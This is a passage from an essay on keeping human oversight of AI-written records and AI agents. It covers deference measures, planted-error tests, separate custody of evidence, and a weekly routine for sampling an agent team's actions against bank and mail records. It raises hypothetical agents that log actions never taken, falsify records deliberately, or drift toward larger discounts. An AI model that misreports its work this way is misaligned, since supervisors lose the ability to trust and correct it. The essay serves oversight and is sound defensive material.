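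Writing down a reviewer's first answer also lets people measure deference. Without a written first answer, nobody can tell whether a reviewer who approves an AI's summary deferred to it or already agreed. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the *switch fraction*, a measure of how often people drop their first answer and adopt the AI's. A manager who knows which summaries were wrong could count how often reviewers switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

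### Planting errors on purpose

Airport security staff look at many bags that contain nothing dangerous, and could easily stop looking carefully. Many airports therefore use software that adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. The software shows that the threat was fictional after the screener reports or misses it. The airport learns how many of these threats each screener catches, and the screener has a reason to look carefully at the next bag.

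A company could plant errors in AI-written records in the same way. Suppose it plants 20 in a month and reviewers catch 12, or 60%. If reviewers also report 12 genuine errors, there were probably about 20, and they missed about eight. The company couldn't have estimated that from the reviewers' reports alone.

With only 20 planted errors, though, the estimate is rough. The true catch rate could plausibly be between 36% and 81%, so there could be about 15 to 33 genuine errors. With 60 of 100 planted errors caught, the range for the catch rate would narrow to 50–70%.

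The calculation also assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. But the errors Axon planted in police reports were unlike those AI tends to make. Planting copies of errors that reviewers have already caught would make the test too easy. It would be better to copy errors found by comparing summaries with the audio, including those that every reviewer missed.

Researchers have already run one-off versions of this test with altered agent logs and prewritten police reports. These experiments show that planted errors can expose weak checking, but not that planting them regularly makes reviewers check better, which is the other argument for it. The best reason to expect some improvement is that specific warnings helped people spot later changes to their word lists. The company should therefore immediately tell reviewers what they missed.

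It also has to remove every planted error before anyone acts on the record. If a false delivery date stays in the file, the record is wrong, and a reviewer who reads it may come to remember the date as true.

### Practising without the machine

Aviation regulators, including the US Federal Aviation Administration, encourage airlines to let pilots fly by hand at suitable times, because a pilot who rarely flies manually may do it badly when the automation fails.

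How much people who rely on AI-held records need to practise depends on the ability. People who had relied on a saved list could still memorise when they had to, so they needed a reason to make the effort more than they needed training. Judging whether an agent's log is plausible is more like flying, which does take practice, because it depends on knowing how the work normally goes.

These two problems call for different remedies, and the two described here are proposals. To keep people paying attention in meetings, a company could record every meeting but withhold the AI summary of a random one in ten until those present have written their own. Since nobody would know in advance which meetings these were, people would have some reason to listen in all of them, but they would lose part of the benefit of offloading. To maintain judgement, supervisors could regularly do a small share of the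 agents' work themselves, such as processing a few orders from start to finish.

The colonoscopy studies don't show how often people need such practice, and the right interval probably differs between tasks. A company that plants errors could find the right interval by varying it and seeing when its reviewers begin to miss more errors.

### Keeping the evidence somewhere else

An early note is of little use if the buyer keeps it in a document that the company's AI assistant can edit, or if the only audio belongs to the firm that sells the notetaker. *Separate custody* means that somebody other than the AI's operator keeps people's notes and the original recordings. The company's legal department could keep them for internal disputes, and each side could keep its own copy for disputes with the supplier.

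A hash chain can't replace a copy. If the operator deletes the audio, the supplier's hash won't bring back the sentence about the deposit.

The human note also needs safeguards, partly against its author. A buyer who has lost money has an obvious motive to invent a note that mentions a deposit. If the buyer emails the note to the custodian before opening the summary, the email's timestamp shows that the note came first.

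The Post Office scandal is a strong argument for separate custody, since the sub-postmasters could not get the records that would have helped them. It doesn't show how well any particular arrangement works. Separate custody also puts privacy at risk, because somebody could leak or misuse each extra copy of a recording. It may be enough to give the custodian the notes from every call but the audio only from calls that involve large sums, and to delete both once the usual period for raising disputes has passed.

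### A week of supervising AI agents

Suppose the furniture company now has a team of AI agents that take 10,000 actions a week, such as placing orders, answering customers and issuing refunds. One supervisor reads an AI-written summary of their work every Friday. The routine proposed below combines parts that researchers have tested on other tasks with parts that rest only on the reasoning above.

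Before opening the summary, the supervisor spends five minutes writing a note like this: "Approved two refunds, both under £200 (certain). Told the agents on Tuesday not to contact Harlow Timber (certain). A customer rang about a sofa that never came (fairly sure, can't remember the name). Expect about 300 orders (guess)." The supervisor then sends the note to a colleague who doesn't run the agents.

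The note covers what the supervisor did, told the agents or dealt with in person, because the supervisor can remember those things. Writing down the guess about orders, though it isn't a memory, makes a surprising total harder to accept without checking. The supervisor should also try to recall what went wrong. In *I'm Not Reading All of That* (2026), a study of software engineers who used coding agents, participants mostly described what happens when everything goes smoothly, and seldom recalled or evaluated the agent's work in any depth.

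Then the supervisor reads the summary. If it lists five approved refunds, or an email to Harlow Timber, somebody checks the original records. The supervisor leaves the first note as it is and adds any corrections underneath, with the reason for each.

Most of the week's actions won't appear in the note, so the team also needs to check a random sample. The table shows how likely a sample of 150 actions is to include at least one with a false record.

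| False records among 10,000 | Chance that 150 checks include at least one |
|---|---|
| 200 | 95% |
| 50 | 53% |
| 10 | 14% |

A random sample is a good way to discover that the records are generally unreliable, but it is likely to miss a few deliberate falsifications. To catch those, the team should check every action above a certain value, such as all refunds over £500.

Half of the sample should come from outside the agents' log. If the team picks 75 entries from the log and looks for each one in the bank statement or the mail server, it can find actions the agents recorded but never took. Actions missing from the log can't be picked this way, so the team also has to pick 75 payments and emails from the bank and the mail server and look for them in the log.

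At four minutes each, 150 checks would take ten hours a week. A small company might spread them over a month, but it would then find problems later. It could also have a program do the matching and have people look only at the mismatches, but the program would have to read the bank's records directly, not the agents' account of them.

The supervisor's memory can't cover the thousands of actions that nobody watched, and writing notes earlier won't change that. Memory and notes will also miss a slow change, such as agents offering slightly larger discounts each week, because no single week would seem unusual. But the supervisor knows what the instructions meant. The log may correctly show that someone told the agents to "clear the old stock" and that they sent 40 chairs to be scrapped, but the supervisor can say that the chairs were supposed to go on sale.
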